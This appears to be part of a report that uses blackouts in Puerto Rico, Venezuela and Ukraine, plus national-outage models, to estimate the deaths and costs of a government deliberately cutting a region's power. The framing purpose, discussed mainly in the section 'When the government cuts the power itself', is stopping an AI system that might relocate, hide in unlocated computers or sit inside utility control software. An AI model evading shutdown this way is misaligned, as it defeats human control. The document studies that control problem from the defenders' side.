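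A random sample can support an estimate for a whole island, and the survey's published interval shows how imprecise its estimate is, so a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is too harsh in dismissing the survey as little better than an opinion poll. The commentary has a stronger objection to the university's model, which was run both with and without the sudden emigration after the storm. The university publicized only the version with emigration, which gives the higher total. Adjusting for emigration makes sense, because people who left no longer add to the island's deaths. But if they were healthier than others of their age, the model would underestimate how many deaths to expect on the island without the storm, and its estimate of 2,975 deaths caused by the storm would be somewhat too high.

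### Electricity, medical care and the storm

Most of these people did not die of injuries from the storm. Even if all 64 deaths in the first official count were direct, they would be only about 2 percent of the 2,975. In the survey, families blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the 38 deaths (about a dozen) and the hurricane directly for nearly one in ten (three or four). These numbers are small, and nobody checked the families' accounts.

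In *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*, Lugo and Rivera (2023) used death certificates to estimate excess deaths by cause. The table gives their results and the explanations they suggested but did not test.

| Cause | Excess deaths, September 20 to October 31 | Excess deaths through February (95 percent interval) | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 247 | 507 (249–787) | Delayed or missed treatment |
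| Alzheimer's and Parkinson's | 130 | 253 (88–445) | Less care in care homes |
| Diabetes | 150 | 225 (33–438) | Poor food, lost medicines, trouble checking blood sugar |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 44 | 172 (73–295) | Partly an ordinary winter season |
| Sepsis | 68 | 140 (43–260) | Lack of clean water, intensive care and drugs |
| Kidney failure | 53 | 111 (27–220) | Dialysis centers without power |
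| Falls | 8 | 31 (−16–102) | No clear increase |
| Traffic accidents | −14 | 22 (−31–100) | No clear increase |

The link to electricity is clearest for kidney failure. Dialysis machines need power and a lot of clean water, and the centers' generators weren't designed to run for long periods. Two-thirds of the excess diabetes deaths came in the first six weeks, including 93 in the first 11 days. Insulin usually keeps for several weeks at room temperature, so spoiled insulin probably explains few of the earliest deaths. Missed meals, lost supplies and closed clinics could have killed people sooner.

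In the survey, 9.5 percent of households reported trouble using breathing equipment that needed electricity, and 14.4 percent couldn't get medicines. Deaths from respiratory disease rose by an estimated 47 in the first six weeks, but the increase over the whole period wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

The harm from losing water is hard to separate from the harm from losing power because pumps and treatment plants need electricity. By the end of 2017, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. A month after the storm, 20 of the island's 51 wastewater plants were still out of service. The blackout may therefore have caused some of the deaths from sepsis, although flooding and broken pipes could also have spread infection.

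The timing of the deaths only partly matches the loss of power. If all the excess deaths in September came after Maria, about 30 more people than usual died each day through the end of October, when nearly every home lacked electricity. The excess fell to about 14 a day in November and December. It was still about 15 a day in January and February, when on average only a little over a quarter of customers lacked power. Loss of power at home can't by itself explain why deaths stayed so high. People may have been dying because they had missed care in the fall. Influenza could also have contributed, and errors in the emigration estimates, which matter most in the later months, could have made the excess look larger than it was.

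In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households had no electricity for the rest of 2017, but Kishore and colleagues found no significant link between remoteness and the death rate. They recorded so few deaths that they could easily have missed a link. Registered deaths were more closely linked to poverty. The risk of death was still raised in February 2018 in the poorest municipalities and among men aged 65 and over, while for most other groups it was near normal within two to four months.

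The average resident went without power for about 84 days in 2017 and another 17 in January and February 2018. For about 3.2 million people that is some 320 million person-days, so 2,975 deaths come to about 9 per million people per day without power. The shorter blackouts in New York in 2003 and Spain in 2025 had almost the same rate. The match is partly luck, since Puerto Rico's deaths include some that the storm would have caused even with the power on. But it suggests that the daily risk neither disappeared as people adapted nor grew many times over as the blackout went on.

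### Generators, neighbors and plane tickets

The Army Corps of Engineers installed more than 2,300 emergency generators at hospitals, relief centers and other public facilities, compared with its previous record of 310 after Hurricane Katrina. More than 700 were still in use in May 2018. The small islands of Vieques and Culebra, which had lost their undersea power line, were still running on generators that December.

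Residents also helped one another. Neighborhood groups opened shared kitchens, and the charity World Central Kitchen worked with local cooks to serve millions of meals. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, the community group Casa Pueblo let neighbors charge phones and run medical devices from the solar panels on its building. But most homes had no panels, and many rooftop systems shut off when the grid fails unless they have a battery and the right controls.

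GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months* reports that 241,251 people left Puerto Rico after the hurricane. The university's estimates imply a larger drop in population of about 280,000, or 8 percent, between mid-September and mid-February. The population had already been shrinking for more than a decade, so some of these people might have left anyway.

In the survey, people who left home and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. About half of those displaced by the hurricane moved elsewhere in Puerto Rico, and 41 percent went to the mainland. Interviewers couldn't ask about households whose members had all left, so the survey probably understates emigration.

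There is less evidence on how businesses coped. In April and May 2018, total electricity sales were back to their pre-storm level while sales to households still lagged, so business and public customers must have been using at least as much power as before. But sales figures don't measure how many small firms had closed for good. Farmers lost about $780 million in crops, more to wind and water than to the blackout.

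### The grid since 2018

Puerto Rico's grid is still fragile. GAO's *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (2026) finds that residents lose power more often than people in any state, and that an island-wide blackout in April 2025 lasted almost two days. Federal agencies have committed about $14 billion to the grid since 2017, but about three-quarters remains unspent. By February 2026, federally funded crews had cleared vegetation along only 400 of a planned 16,000 miles of lines. The Department of Energy has also canceled or redirected about $715 million meant for solar projects in communities and low-income homes.

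Large outages continued in 2026. Power plant failures cut off more than 310,000 customers in July (García Melazzo, *Generation problems at EcoEléctrica and Aguirre left more than 310,000 customers*, 2026), and a substation fault cut off more than 200,000 in September (Guillama Capella, *Falla interna en subestación causó apagón que dejó más de 200,000 abonados*, 2026). On the afternoon of November 11, 105,611 customers had no power, many of them because of load shedding, according to Noticias en Línea Puerto Rico's *Apagón deja más de 100,000 sin luz* (2026). Later that month, the island's Supreme Court let the government proceed with canceling the contract of LUMA, the private company that runs the lines, according to *LUMA* (2026), an opinion piece in Claridad.

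### What carries over to a deliberate cut

The time it took to restore power in Puerto Rico is mostly not a guide to how long a deliberate regional disconnection would last. Maria destroyed the lines, while a disconnection would leave them standing, so operators could restore power in a day or two once the government allowed it. The blackout would last for months only if the government chose to keep the power off or if the grid was seriously damaged during the cut or the restart.

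The deaths are more relevant, because people miss dialysis and clinics close whatever the reason for the outage. At 9 deaths per million people per day, a 30-day cut in the example region would kill about 2,700 people. The rate could be lower there because roads and buildings would be undamaged, or much higher in a cold winter, which Puerto Rico doesn't have.

Puerto Rico's rate also depended on help from the mainland, which still had power. A blacked-out region whose neighbors had power could get help faster than an island can, because trucks and buses could drive in. The example region, with 10 million people, would need about 7,000 emergency generators to match the number Puerto Rico had per person.

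If 8 percent of the population left, as in Puerto Rico, about 800,000 people would need somewhere to go. More could leave by road than by plane, but many of the old and sick would probably stay behind.

A realistic death count could also take much longer than it did in Spain. At the end of 2017, Puerto Rico's official count was still 64, though the true toll by then was probably about 2,000. The government didn't correct the count until almost two weeks after the last customers got power back.

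## Venezuela in 2019 and Ukraine since 2022

Venezuela and Ukraine have both had blackouts as large as a regional disconnection might cause, but their people coped very differently. Most of Venezuela lost power for days in March 2019, and people were looting shops in Caracas by the third night. Ukraine is now in its fifth winter of Russian attacks on its grid. Last winter, many homes had only a few hours of power a day in severe cold, but there was no comparable breakdown of public order.

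### Five blackouts in five weeks

In 2019, Venezuela got 70 to 80 percent of its electricity from the Guri hydroelectric dam in the southeast, carried over long 765,000-volt lines. The supply failed at 4:56 p.m. on Thursday, March 7. According to engineers at the Central University of Venezuela and sources at Corpoelec, the state utility, a brush fire overheated the lines and protective equipment disconnected them. Guri was then producing far more power than the grid could take, so its turbines sped up and operators had to disconnect the generators. Two smaller dams nearby couldn't steady the grid's frequency. Most fuel-burning plants were idle, and the New York Times reported that none of the government's dozen or more backup plants worked.

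Operators tried several times to restart Guri. José Aguilar, a consultant who reviewed the grid's output during the blackout, said the attempts caused an explosion at a nearby substation and damaged other equipment. Thousands of skilled workers had already left the utility or the country.

Some areas had power again by March 12, but Caracas had only part of its supply and western areas near Colombia had none. Much of the country had power by March 14. On March 25 another blackout hit 14 to 16 of the 23 states, and most cities took until March 28 to recover. Two more followed on March 29 and 30. In total, the country went without power for at least ten days that month.

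The government then tried rationing electricity. It shortened the working day and on April 5 published a timetable of three-hour cuts that excluded Caracas. On April 9 the power failed in more than 20 states, including at times when no cut was scheduled. In Zulia, the western state whose capital is Maracaibo, planned cuts reached 12 hours a day.

### Sabotage or neglect

President Nicolás Maduro blamed a U.S. cyberattack for the first blackout. His government blamed hackers for the blackout of March 25, and Maduro later suggested that a sniper had caused it. The government published no evidence for any of these claims.

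The evidence for neglect is much better. NASA satellite images show a fire near Guri that began the day before the blackout, and nobody had cut back the vegetation along the lines since 2018. That year, intelligence agents arrested a union leader who had warned that a blackout was likely. Some Venezuelan experts also argued that hackers couldn't have reached Guri because its controls aren't connected to the internet. This argument is weaker because attackers can carry malicious software into an isolated system by hand. But even a successful attack on Guri wouldn't explain why the backup plants failed or why the grid kept collapsing for weeks. American sanctions may have contributed by reducing the fuel supply for other plants.

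### Deaths, water and looting

By March 13, doctors and other groups had reported at least 43 deaths and attributed at least 26 of them directly to the loss of power. Julio Castro, a doctor, said the figure of 26 came from the records of 40 medical centers and the true number was certainly higher. Codevida, a coalition of health groups, reported that 15 dialysis patients had died. A senior medical official told the New York Times that 47 people had died at Maracaibo's main hospital and blamed the blackout for half of those deaths. These counts may overlap, so adding them could count some deaths twice. The government denied that the blackout had killed anyone.

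None of the counts covers people who died at home. At the rate of about 9 deaths per million people per day found in New York, Spain and Puerto Rico, five days without power would have killed about 1,350 of Venezuela's roughly 30 million people. This is only an illustration, because Venezuela had largely stopped publishing the health statistics needed to check it, and its hospitals were in far worse condition than those in the other three places. *Health crisis in Venezuela* (Espinosa and Mirinaviciute, 2019) describes a health system that had already collapsed before the blackouts. *When the earth shakes on fragile foundations*, a paper on the earthquakes of June 2026, reports that many Venezuelan hospitals couldn't maintain water, electricity or medical gases for more than 72 hours in an outage.

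The water supply failed soon after the power did. Caracas needs about 20,000 liters of water a second, most of it pumped uphill. A former head of the city's water company said the flow dropped to 13,000 liters a second and then stopped, and that the main cities had no new water for more than four days. People filled containers from mountain streams and from the Guaire, a river polluted with sewage. Doctors reported surges in diarrhea, typhoid and hepatitis A.

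The looting was worst in Maracaibo. The New York Times counted 523 looted stores there in one week, and the business federation Fedecámaras counted more than 350 across the state of Zulia in two days. Police and soldiers often came late or not at all. Gasoline and drinking water were also running out, so the blackout was only part of the cause. Maracaibo had been living with long outages since 2017, so being used to power cuts didn't prevent the looting.

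Phone and internet service mostly failed too, with 96 percent of the country's telecommunications down after an explosion at a power station on March 9. *Tracking electricity losses and their perceived causes* (2023) compares satellite measurements of light in Caracas that month with 752 tweets about the blackouts. Tweets were somewhat more common on darker nights, but the correlation was weak (−0.375, p = 0.049). Officials who couldn't phone a region would therefore learn little about its mood from social media.

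The head of Fedecámaras estimated losses at $200 million a day. The investment bank Torino Capital put the total at about $1 billion, or five days at that rate. Both figures are rough, and they are a poor guide to what a blackout would cost a rich country, since $1 billion is only about $33 per Venezuelan, while the low estimate for one day in the example region is $130 per person. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the blackout. Aluminum smelters have to stay hot, and the loss of power damaged equipment at the state-owned producer Venalum. Sidor, the largest steelmaker, also stopped production. Oil output averaged 890,000 barrels a day in March, according to Bloomberg, and briefly fell to about 600,000.

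### Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid

Russia began large-scale strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2022) reports 92 attacks on energy infrastructure by mid-November and power cuts in 10.7 million households, about half the population. The head of Ukrenergo, the grid operator, said that no thermal or hydroelectric plant was fully intact and that missiles had hit practically every key substation at least once, according to UBN's *The Russians have damaged almost all large thermal and hydroelectric power plants* (2022).

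Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Industry Research Center in Ukraine, estimated that strikes on November 15 halved generating capacity. Engineers could repair only 10 to 20 percent of the damage in the following week. On November 21, Kharchenko warned that more strikes in quick succession could black out the whole country for 3 to 10 days.

In the blackout two days later, strikes damaged the system and its frequency fell, and protective equipment disconnected every reactor at the Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytskyi nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine 'doing everything possible to restore nuclear generation as soon as possible'*). The energy ministry said that almost all thermal and hydroelectric plants also stopped (Interfax-Ukraine, *DTEK announces resumption of operation of its power plants, power grids*). Kyiv's mayor said that 80 percent of customers there had no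 electricity and about as many had no water (Interfax, *Almost all power generating facilities halted in Ukraine*), but the UN reported that the entire city had no water. Neighboring Moldova, whose grid is linked to Ukraine's, also had blackouts, according to Energy Daily.

All of Ukraine's nuclear plants lost outside power at once for the first time, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. At Zaporizhzhia, eight diesel generators ran from about 3:30 p.m. until shortly before 9 the next morning. The plant had enough diesel fuel for at least ten days.

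Recovery was much faster than Kharchenko had feared. He says in Media Center Ukraine's *Power Engineers Returned the System to Operation in 10–11 Hours After Blackout* (2022) that the grid was working as a single system again within 10 to 11 hours because automatic protection had left the plants able to restart quickly. Recovery was still slower than after earlier attacks because nuclear plants came back later than hydroelectric and thermal plants (Babel's *All power plants in Ukraine are gradually returning to work*). On November 25 the grid still had only about 70 percent of the power it needed, but critical services were running. Kharchenko expected scheduled outages to resume soon, with most people getting at least 16 to 18 hours of electricity a day.

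### Worse winters

In 2024, Russia concentrated more on power plants, which take longer to replace than substation equipment. A UN report covered nine waves of strikes between March and August (Cyprus Mail, *Russian attacks on Ukraine power grid probably violate humanitarian law*, 2024). Ukraine lost about 9 GW of generating capacity, according to a summary of the report by DTEK, the country's largest private energy company (*UN human rights report says Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system breached*). By November, Russian attacks had destroyed 65 percent of Ukraine's capacity to produce energy (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine will face severe hardship if Russia targets its energy grid*, 2024).

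The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest so far. The UN's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating facilities between October and March. It was also the coldest winter since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C (UN (2026)). Most homes in Ukrainian cities get heat and hot water through pipes from central plants. Strikes on two of these plants in Kyiv cut off heating to nearly 6,000 apartment buildings each time, and by February the city had told more than 1,100 buildings that their heating wouldn't return that winter (UN (2026)).

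Russia resumed heavy attacks in the fall of 2026. By early November, strikes had destroyed all power generation inside Kyiv, experts said in NV's *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water* (2026). On November 8, attacks left 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region without electricity (RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*). About a week later, almost 700,000 families across the country had no power, according to Mukhina's *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026).

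Most Ukrainian regions had scheduled outages around the clock on December 5, 2026, with customers losing power in turn. Utilities divide customers into six groups, and Ukrinform's *Від 0,5 до 3 черг* (2026) reports that they cut power to between half a group and three groups at a time that day. If utilities share the outages equally, cutting three of the six groups at a time leaves each household without power for 12 hours a day.

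| Period | Hours a day without power |
|---|---|
| Late November 2022, expected after the blackout | 6–8 |
| Winter of 2024–25, forecast | 4–18 |
| Winter of 2025–26 | 16–17 on average, about 22 at the worst times |
| December 5, 2026, calculated from the number of groups off | 2–12 |

The 2024–25 forecast is from the UN report that DTEK summarizes. The 2025–26 average is an estimate for children by the charity World Vision, which also found that families in some areas went without heating, electricity or water for up to 36 hours, according to Inter Press Service.

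### How Ukraine kept going

As in South Africa, published schedules let people prepare for each cut, which matters most for those who depend on medical equipment. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman in Kyiv whose mother, a cancer patient, needed an oxygen concentrator. When the power failed, the mother's blood oxygen dropped to a dangerous 70 percent within minutes. A car battery could run the machine for two hours. A charity later lent the family a portable one that ran for six hours on its battery, long enough to get through a typical scheduled cut.

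Utilities can't always keep to the schedule, because each large attack brings emergency cuts. Beginning in late 2022, the government opened thousands of public shelters with generators, where people can warm up, charge phones and get online during outages. UN monitors visited warming tents in January 2026. Hospitals, shops and apartment buildings bought generators too, and the country imported hundreds of thousands of them in the first winter. Generators can run lights and pumps, but they can't replace a city's heating plants.

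Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion. By the end of 2024 it could import about 2.1 GW, roughly a tenth of its winter peak demand. These imports are too small to replace the output of the lost power plants, but they shorten the power cuts.

Large transformers are harder to replace. Much of Ukraine's high-voltage network runs at 330,000 or 750,000 volts, which few other European countries use, so donors had few suitable spares. Workers have built protective structures around some transformers, but Mukhina reports that only a third had them in November 2026.

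Repair crews have probably mattered as much as equipment. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* that repairs around Kyiv take four days, and that new strikes can damage equipment before crews finish. The work is dangerous. DTEK said that strikes in October and November 2022 killed 3 of its employees and injured 22.

### The cost to health and the economy

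Nobody has a good estimate of how many Ukrainians the outages have killed. The UN recorded 1,272 civilian deaths between December 2025 and May 2026, but that figure covers deaths from weapons and fighting, so it wouldn't include someone who died because an outage stopped their oxygen machine. Excess deaths would be hard to interpret because the war affects mortality in many other ways and millions of people have left the country.

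Marvi, Sikder and colleagues (2025), in *Winter's Toll*, surveyed 2,311 households about the winter of 2022–23. About 75 percent of respondents reported respiratory infections or symptoms, and 3.8 percent reported cold injuries such as frostbite (10 percent among older adults). The respiratory figure is weak evidence of harm from the outages because it includes coughs and runny noses and the survey has no ordinary winter for comparison. The cold injuries are stronger evidence, but respondents diagnosed themselves. The survey was also online and limited to people aged 18 to 72, so it probably missed many of those worst affected.

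UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) reports a joint estimate by Ukraine, the World Bank, the European Commission and the UN that rebuilding Ukraine's whole economy will cost almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times the country's annual output. In *Denys Shmyhal* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Energy gives the energy sector's share as $90.6 billion, of which $71 billion is for power generation. The sector needed $4.9 billion for urgent repairs in 2026 alone. These figures include modernization and leave out what homes and businesses lost during outages. Because a deliberate cut would leave the power plants standing, the figures are of little use for estimating its cost.

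### Why Ukraine coped better

The simplest explanation is that Ukraine's outages were usually partial, so most people had some electricity each day or could find it nearby, while much of Venezuela had none for days in March 2019. The blackout of November 23 supports this explanation, because Ukraine lost nearly all its power but had begun reconnecting people by the next day. Nobody knows how Ukrainians would have behaved in the 3-to-10-day blackout that Kharchenko feared.

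Partial loss can't be the whole explanation, though. In the winter of 2025–26, some Ukrainian families went 36 hours without power, heating or water, about half a day less than Caracas had gone when the looting began, and they were much colder. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that the rest of Ukraine still had shops, fuel and working emergency services. Another is that Venezuela was already short of food, medicine and cash before the blackout.

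Timetables for power cuts helped, but only when people could believe them. Venezuela published one in April 2019, and four days later the power failed at a time when it was scheduled to be on. Ukraine's timetables also fail after large attacks, but people can see why. Ukrainian officials have also made some promises they could keep. On November 23, 2022, a presidential aide said the system would recover within hours, and most of it did.

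Outside help matters over several years. Bjerde (2026), the World Bank's managing director of operations, said that the World Bank Group had raised more than $88 billion for Ukraine since the invasion and paid out nearly $66 billion, though much of this was for ordinary government spending. Venezuela's opposition-led legislature asked several countries for assistance, while Maduro wanted Russia, China, Iran and Cuba to help investigate the alleged cyberattack. Working protection systems and experienced operators are a better explanation than outside money for why Ukraine's grid recovered in 10 to 11 hours in 2022. Venezuela had too few of both.

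Both governments told their people that a foreign enemy had cut off the power, but Ukrainians could hear the explosions and see the damaged buildings, while Venezuelans had only the word of a government whose legitimacy was in dispute. Many Venezuelans ridiculed the story about the sniper. The Venezuelan authorities also arrested a journalist, Luis Carlos Díaz, and accused him of instigating the blackout.

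Trust is the hardest of these explanations to test. Ukrainians may have endured the outages because they trusted their government, were determined to resist Russia, or had food and some electricity, and all three were probably true. The people who remained may also have been more willing or better able to cope than those who left. By November 2024 the war had driven 6.7 million people abroad and displaced another 3.7 million within Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times, though most were fleeing the fighting rather than power cuts.

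### When the government cuts the power itself

A government that blacked out a region to stop an AI system would have difficulty copying Ukraine's approach of giving each district a few hours of electricity a day. Those hours would make the cut much easier to endure, but they would also restart any computers that officials hadn't located, which are the main reason to consider a regional cut.

Public acceptance would be a serious problem. People can't see an AI system, and officials might want to keep some of the evidence secret. To residents without power, the official explanation might sound more like Maduro's claim of a cyberattack than like Ukraine's reports of missile strikes, and they might not believe it even if it were true. They would also know that their own government had switched off the power. If the region had voted for the opposition, many would suspect a political motive.

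The government could make its case more credible by having people it doesn't control, such as judges, opposition leaders or foreign experts, examine the evidence. Confirmation from the company that built the AI system would also help. Most of this would have to happen before the power cut, because phone and internet service would fail soon afterward. But every hour of public discussion would give the system more time to move.

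Officials probably couldn't promise when the power would return, but they could announce fixed times for reviewing the decision and say where people could find water, heat and dialysis. Those promises would have to be modest enough to keep, because people have less reason to believe a new timetable after one like Venezuela's has failed.

If many people rejected the explanation, the cut might not last long enough to work. Utility crews could refuse orders or reconnect feeders, and owners could truck their computers out of the region. Police would have to guard shops, fuel depots and water supplies while their own families were without power. In Venezuela, looting began within three days. A richer region with intact roads and well-stocked shops might hold out longer, but it would be unwise to plan on a cut of more than a few days unless heated shelters, water deliveries and police from outside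 the region were already in place.

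## Estimates for a national outage lasting months

No rich country has lost its whole grid for months. Puerto Rico came closest, but the US mainland still had power and could send food, fuel and repair crews. Estimates for a national outage therefore come from testimony, scenarios and models, and the best-known estimate has the least evidence behind it.

### Up to 90 percent of Americans

Some American officials and campaigners say that up to 90 percent of the country's population would die within a year if a nuclear electromagnetic pulse shut down the grid by destroying transformers and control equipment.

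The estimate that 90 percent of Americans would die came up at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on July 10, 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In it, a pulse shuts down the country, and a year later 90 percent of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the threat, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He conceded that nobody had experienced such a loss, but thought a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

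Later speakers credited the figure to more authoritative sources. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a House committee that two-thirds of Americans would probably die and that other experts put the loss closer to 90 percent. In Senate testimony reported by Power Magazine, Woolsey attributed both estimates to the commission's 2008 report. The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* also credits the commission with the 90 percent figure. But The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, also written by a believer in the threat, quotes commission member Lowell Wood as saying the commission estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more." None of these accounts includes a calculation beyond Graham's remark about a rural economy.

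Critics have mostly attacked the figure's origin. NewsBusters, a conservative site that defends the warnings, quotes Popular Mechanics as saying the claim was "directly pulled from a science fiction novel." That is a fair account of how it reached Congress, but it doesn't show the number is wrong. Graham's reasoning is more open to criticism. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but Wood compared life after a pulse to the 1880s, and the 1880 census counted 50 million. Using 50 million instead would lower the toll from 90 percent to about 83 percent. More importantly, a country's past population isn't the most its land can feed.

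The claim is also far higher than measured deaths suggest. At about 9 deaths per million people per day, the rate in New York, Spain and Puerto Rico, a year without power would kill about 1.1 million of 326 million Americans, or 0.3 percent. To reach 90 percent, hunger, thirst and disease would have to multiply the toll by about 270. They could raise it a great deal, because all three places had help from neighbors with power. But the 90 percent figure depends entirely on how badly food and water supplies would fail, which nobody has measured.

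The Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports advocates' estimates of 574 deaths for a one-day national blackout and more than 200 million for a year-long one. The one-day estimate is oddly low, at a fifth of what the measured rate implies.

Another dispute is over how much equipment a pulse would destroy. In The Washington Times (2017), supporters of the commission call an analysis by EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, erroneous and point out that damage to far less than 1 percent of a grid can black out all of it, as in 2003. But the 2003 blackout is poor evidence for a year without power, because protective equipment had prevented damage and the grid recovered within days, as Graham himself told the House committee.

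### The Lloyd's scenario

A better-documented estimate covers weeks instead of a year. *Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers infect the control rooms of power plants in the northeastern United States. On a July day, they damage 50 generators, about 7 percent of the region's large ones, by connecting them to the grid out of sync. The blackout cuts power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C.

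The researchers modeled three versions.

| | Shortest | Middle | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90 percent of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
| Direct losses to businesses, households and public services | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost national output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
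| Insurance claims | $21 billion | $40 billion | $71 billion |

The direct losses are based on the value of undelivered electricity for each part of the economy. In the two longer versions, these losses are about $6,200 per megawatt-hour, well within the range used earlier for the example region.

For the loss of national output, the researchers assumed that the affected area's exports would stop and that its consumption and labor productivity would fall by half while the power was off. In the shortest version, 29.5 percent of the country's people lose power for 3.78 days of a 91-day quarter. The drop in national consumption for that quarter is then:

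0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5 = 0.61 percent

The researchers put these drops into a model of the world economy, along with an assumed fall in market confidence of 5, 10 or 20 percent. Lost output is 4.0 times the direct losses in the shortest scenario and 4.6 times in the longest, as businesses relocate and investors go elsewhere. Part of that increase comes from the larger confidence shock the researchers assumed for longer outages, so it isn't independent evidence that long outages do disproportionate harm.

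Lloyd's presents the scenario as a stress test for insurers and calls it improbable. The scenario includes looting, deaths in nursing homes and a chemical leak that sickens 10,000 people, but these events are part of the narrative rather than results of the model, and Lloyd's gives no estimate of total deaths. The scenario is also a poor guide to a national outage because more than two-thirds of Americans keep their power throughout.

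The damaged generators take an average of three and a half to five and a half months to return to service, but the region recovers much sooner because other plants can supply it. Parts of New York City wait up to two weeks for power, mainly because utilities don't know what caused the damage and are afraid to reconnect. If an AI system had been inside the utilities' control software, their engineers might hesitate for the same reason, even if every generator were intact.

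### When mutual aid runs out

In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials that advises the president, examined outages lasting weeks or months across several states. Such an outage would be more than utilities could handle by lending one another crews and equipment, and the council concluded that existing national plans and resources would also be inadequate. It proposed, among other measures, community enclaves where essential services would share a protected power supply so that people nearby could stay in their homes.

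Mutual aid kept the disasters in earlier sections from getting worse. In a national outage, every region would need diesel at once, and the refineries that make it need electricity. Hospitals, waterworks and telephone companies can buy more generators, but they would all draw on the same shrinking stock of fuel.

Water is probably the most urgent problem. Waterworks need regular deliveries of chemicals as well as electricity. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites simulations in which power outages caused by a hurricane cut the resilience of a drinking water system by nearly half. In a separate model, placing local generators near pumping stations improved resilience by about 13 percent. Both figures are based on modelers' scales and can't be converted into the number of people without water. Sewage makes the shortage more dangerous. In the Lloyd's scenario,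 treatment plants without power spill sewage into a water supply that serves 2 million people.

Food lasts a little longer, and Graham told the House committee that an average city has about three days' supply. A short blackout spoils food in refrigerators, but trucks restock the shops once it ends. In a long one, the trucks run short of fuel and warehouses lose their cold storage and computers. If the outage continues into the harvest, farmers may also lack fuel to bring in the next year's food.

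Destroyed transformers could extend all of this for months or years. Manufacturers often build the largest ones to order for a particular site. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that making one took 12 to 24 months in 2023. Demand from data centers and new power plants has grown since then, so the wait may well be longer now. The factories also need electricity, so a country that had lost many transformers would have to buy replacements abroad, and in a worldwide disaster it might find no supplier.

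Industrial output can also fall much further than capacity. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on global catastrophes, cites Japan in the Second World War, which lost about 30 percent of its industrial capacity while production fell by about 80 percent. Shortages of imported materials must explain some of that fall, but in an outage, too, a factory with power can't run if its suppliers have none.

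### Feeding people without electricity

Moersdorf and colleagues modeled what a worldwide loss of electricity would do to farming. They collected data on yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat, for small areas across the world. They then fitted a model of this form to each crop:

log(expected yield) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

The *x* terms stand for nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. As in Anderson and Bell's model of deaths, each factor changes the result by a percentage. The researchers fitted the model to 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.

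In the first year of the scenario, farmers have no electric irrigation and only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticides, but their tractors still run on stored diesel. After that, the stocks are gone and farmers plow with animals.

| Crop | Fall in world yield, first year | Fall once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Corn | 30 percent | 48 percent |
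| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |

North American crop yields fall by about 30 percent at first and almost 48 percent later, and by 75 percent in some heavily industrialized farming areas. The real losses would probably be larger, because the model does not account for seed supplies, modern crop varieties bred for heavy fertilizer use, or farmers' inexperience with older methods. An earlier estimate based on historical yields was a 60 percent fall. The assumption about fuel is also optimistic, because world diesel stocks would cover about 16 months of farmers' needs only if hospitals, trucks and generators used none of them.

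Even these losses don't by themselves imply that most Americans would starve. According to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), the corn that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people. If yields fell by 48 percent, the land that grew this corn could still provide calories for about 310 million, nearly the whole US population. People can't live on corn alone, and someone would have to harvest it, mill it and carry it to the cities without electricity. But these figures suggest that a famine in the first year or two would result mainly from failed transport and organization, which a government can prepare for, rather than from a lack of farmland.

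García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world has about six months of food in stock. Animals eat 36 percent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 percent go to fuel and other uses. Giving all of those calories to people instead would raise the available supply by about 70 percent, enough to feed another 4 billion. The review also considers less familiar foods, such as seaweed, and calls for trials of how quickly producers could increase output.

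There is less research on restarting industry. Jehn and colleagues suggest stockpiling critical goods, using gas made from wood as a fuel, and setting up shortwave radio networks for backup communication. Moersdorf and colleagues assume people can make enough hand tools and carts, and say yields would fall further otherwise. Much of this work comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and the studies share authors and data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Nobody has tested the plans on a large scale.

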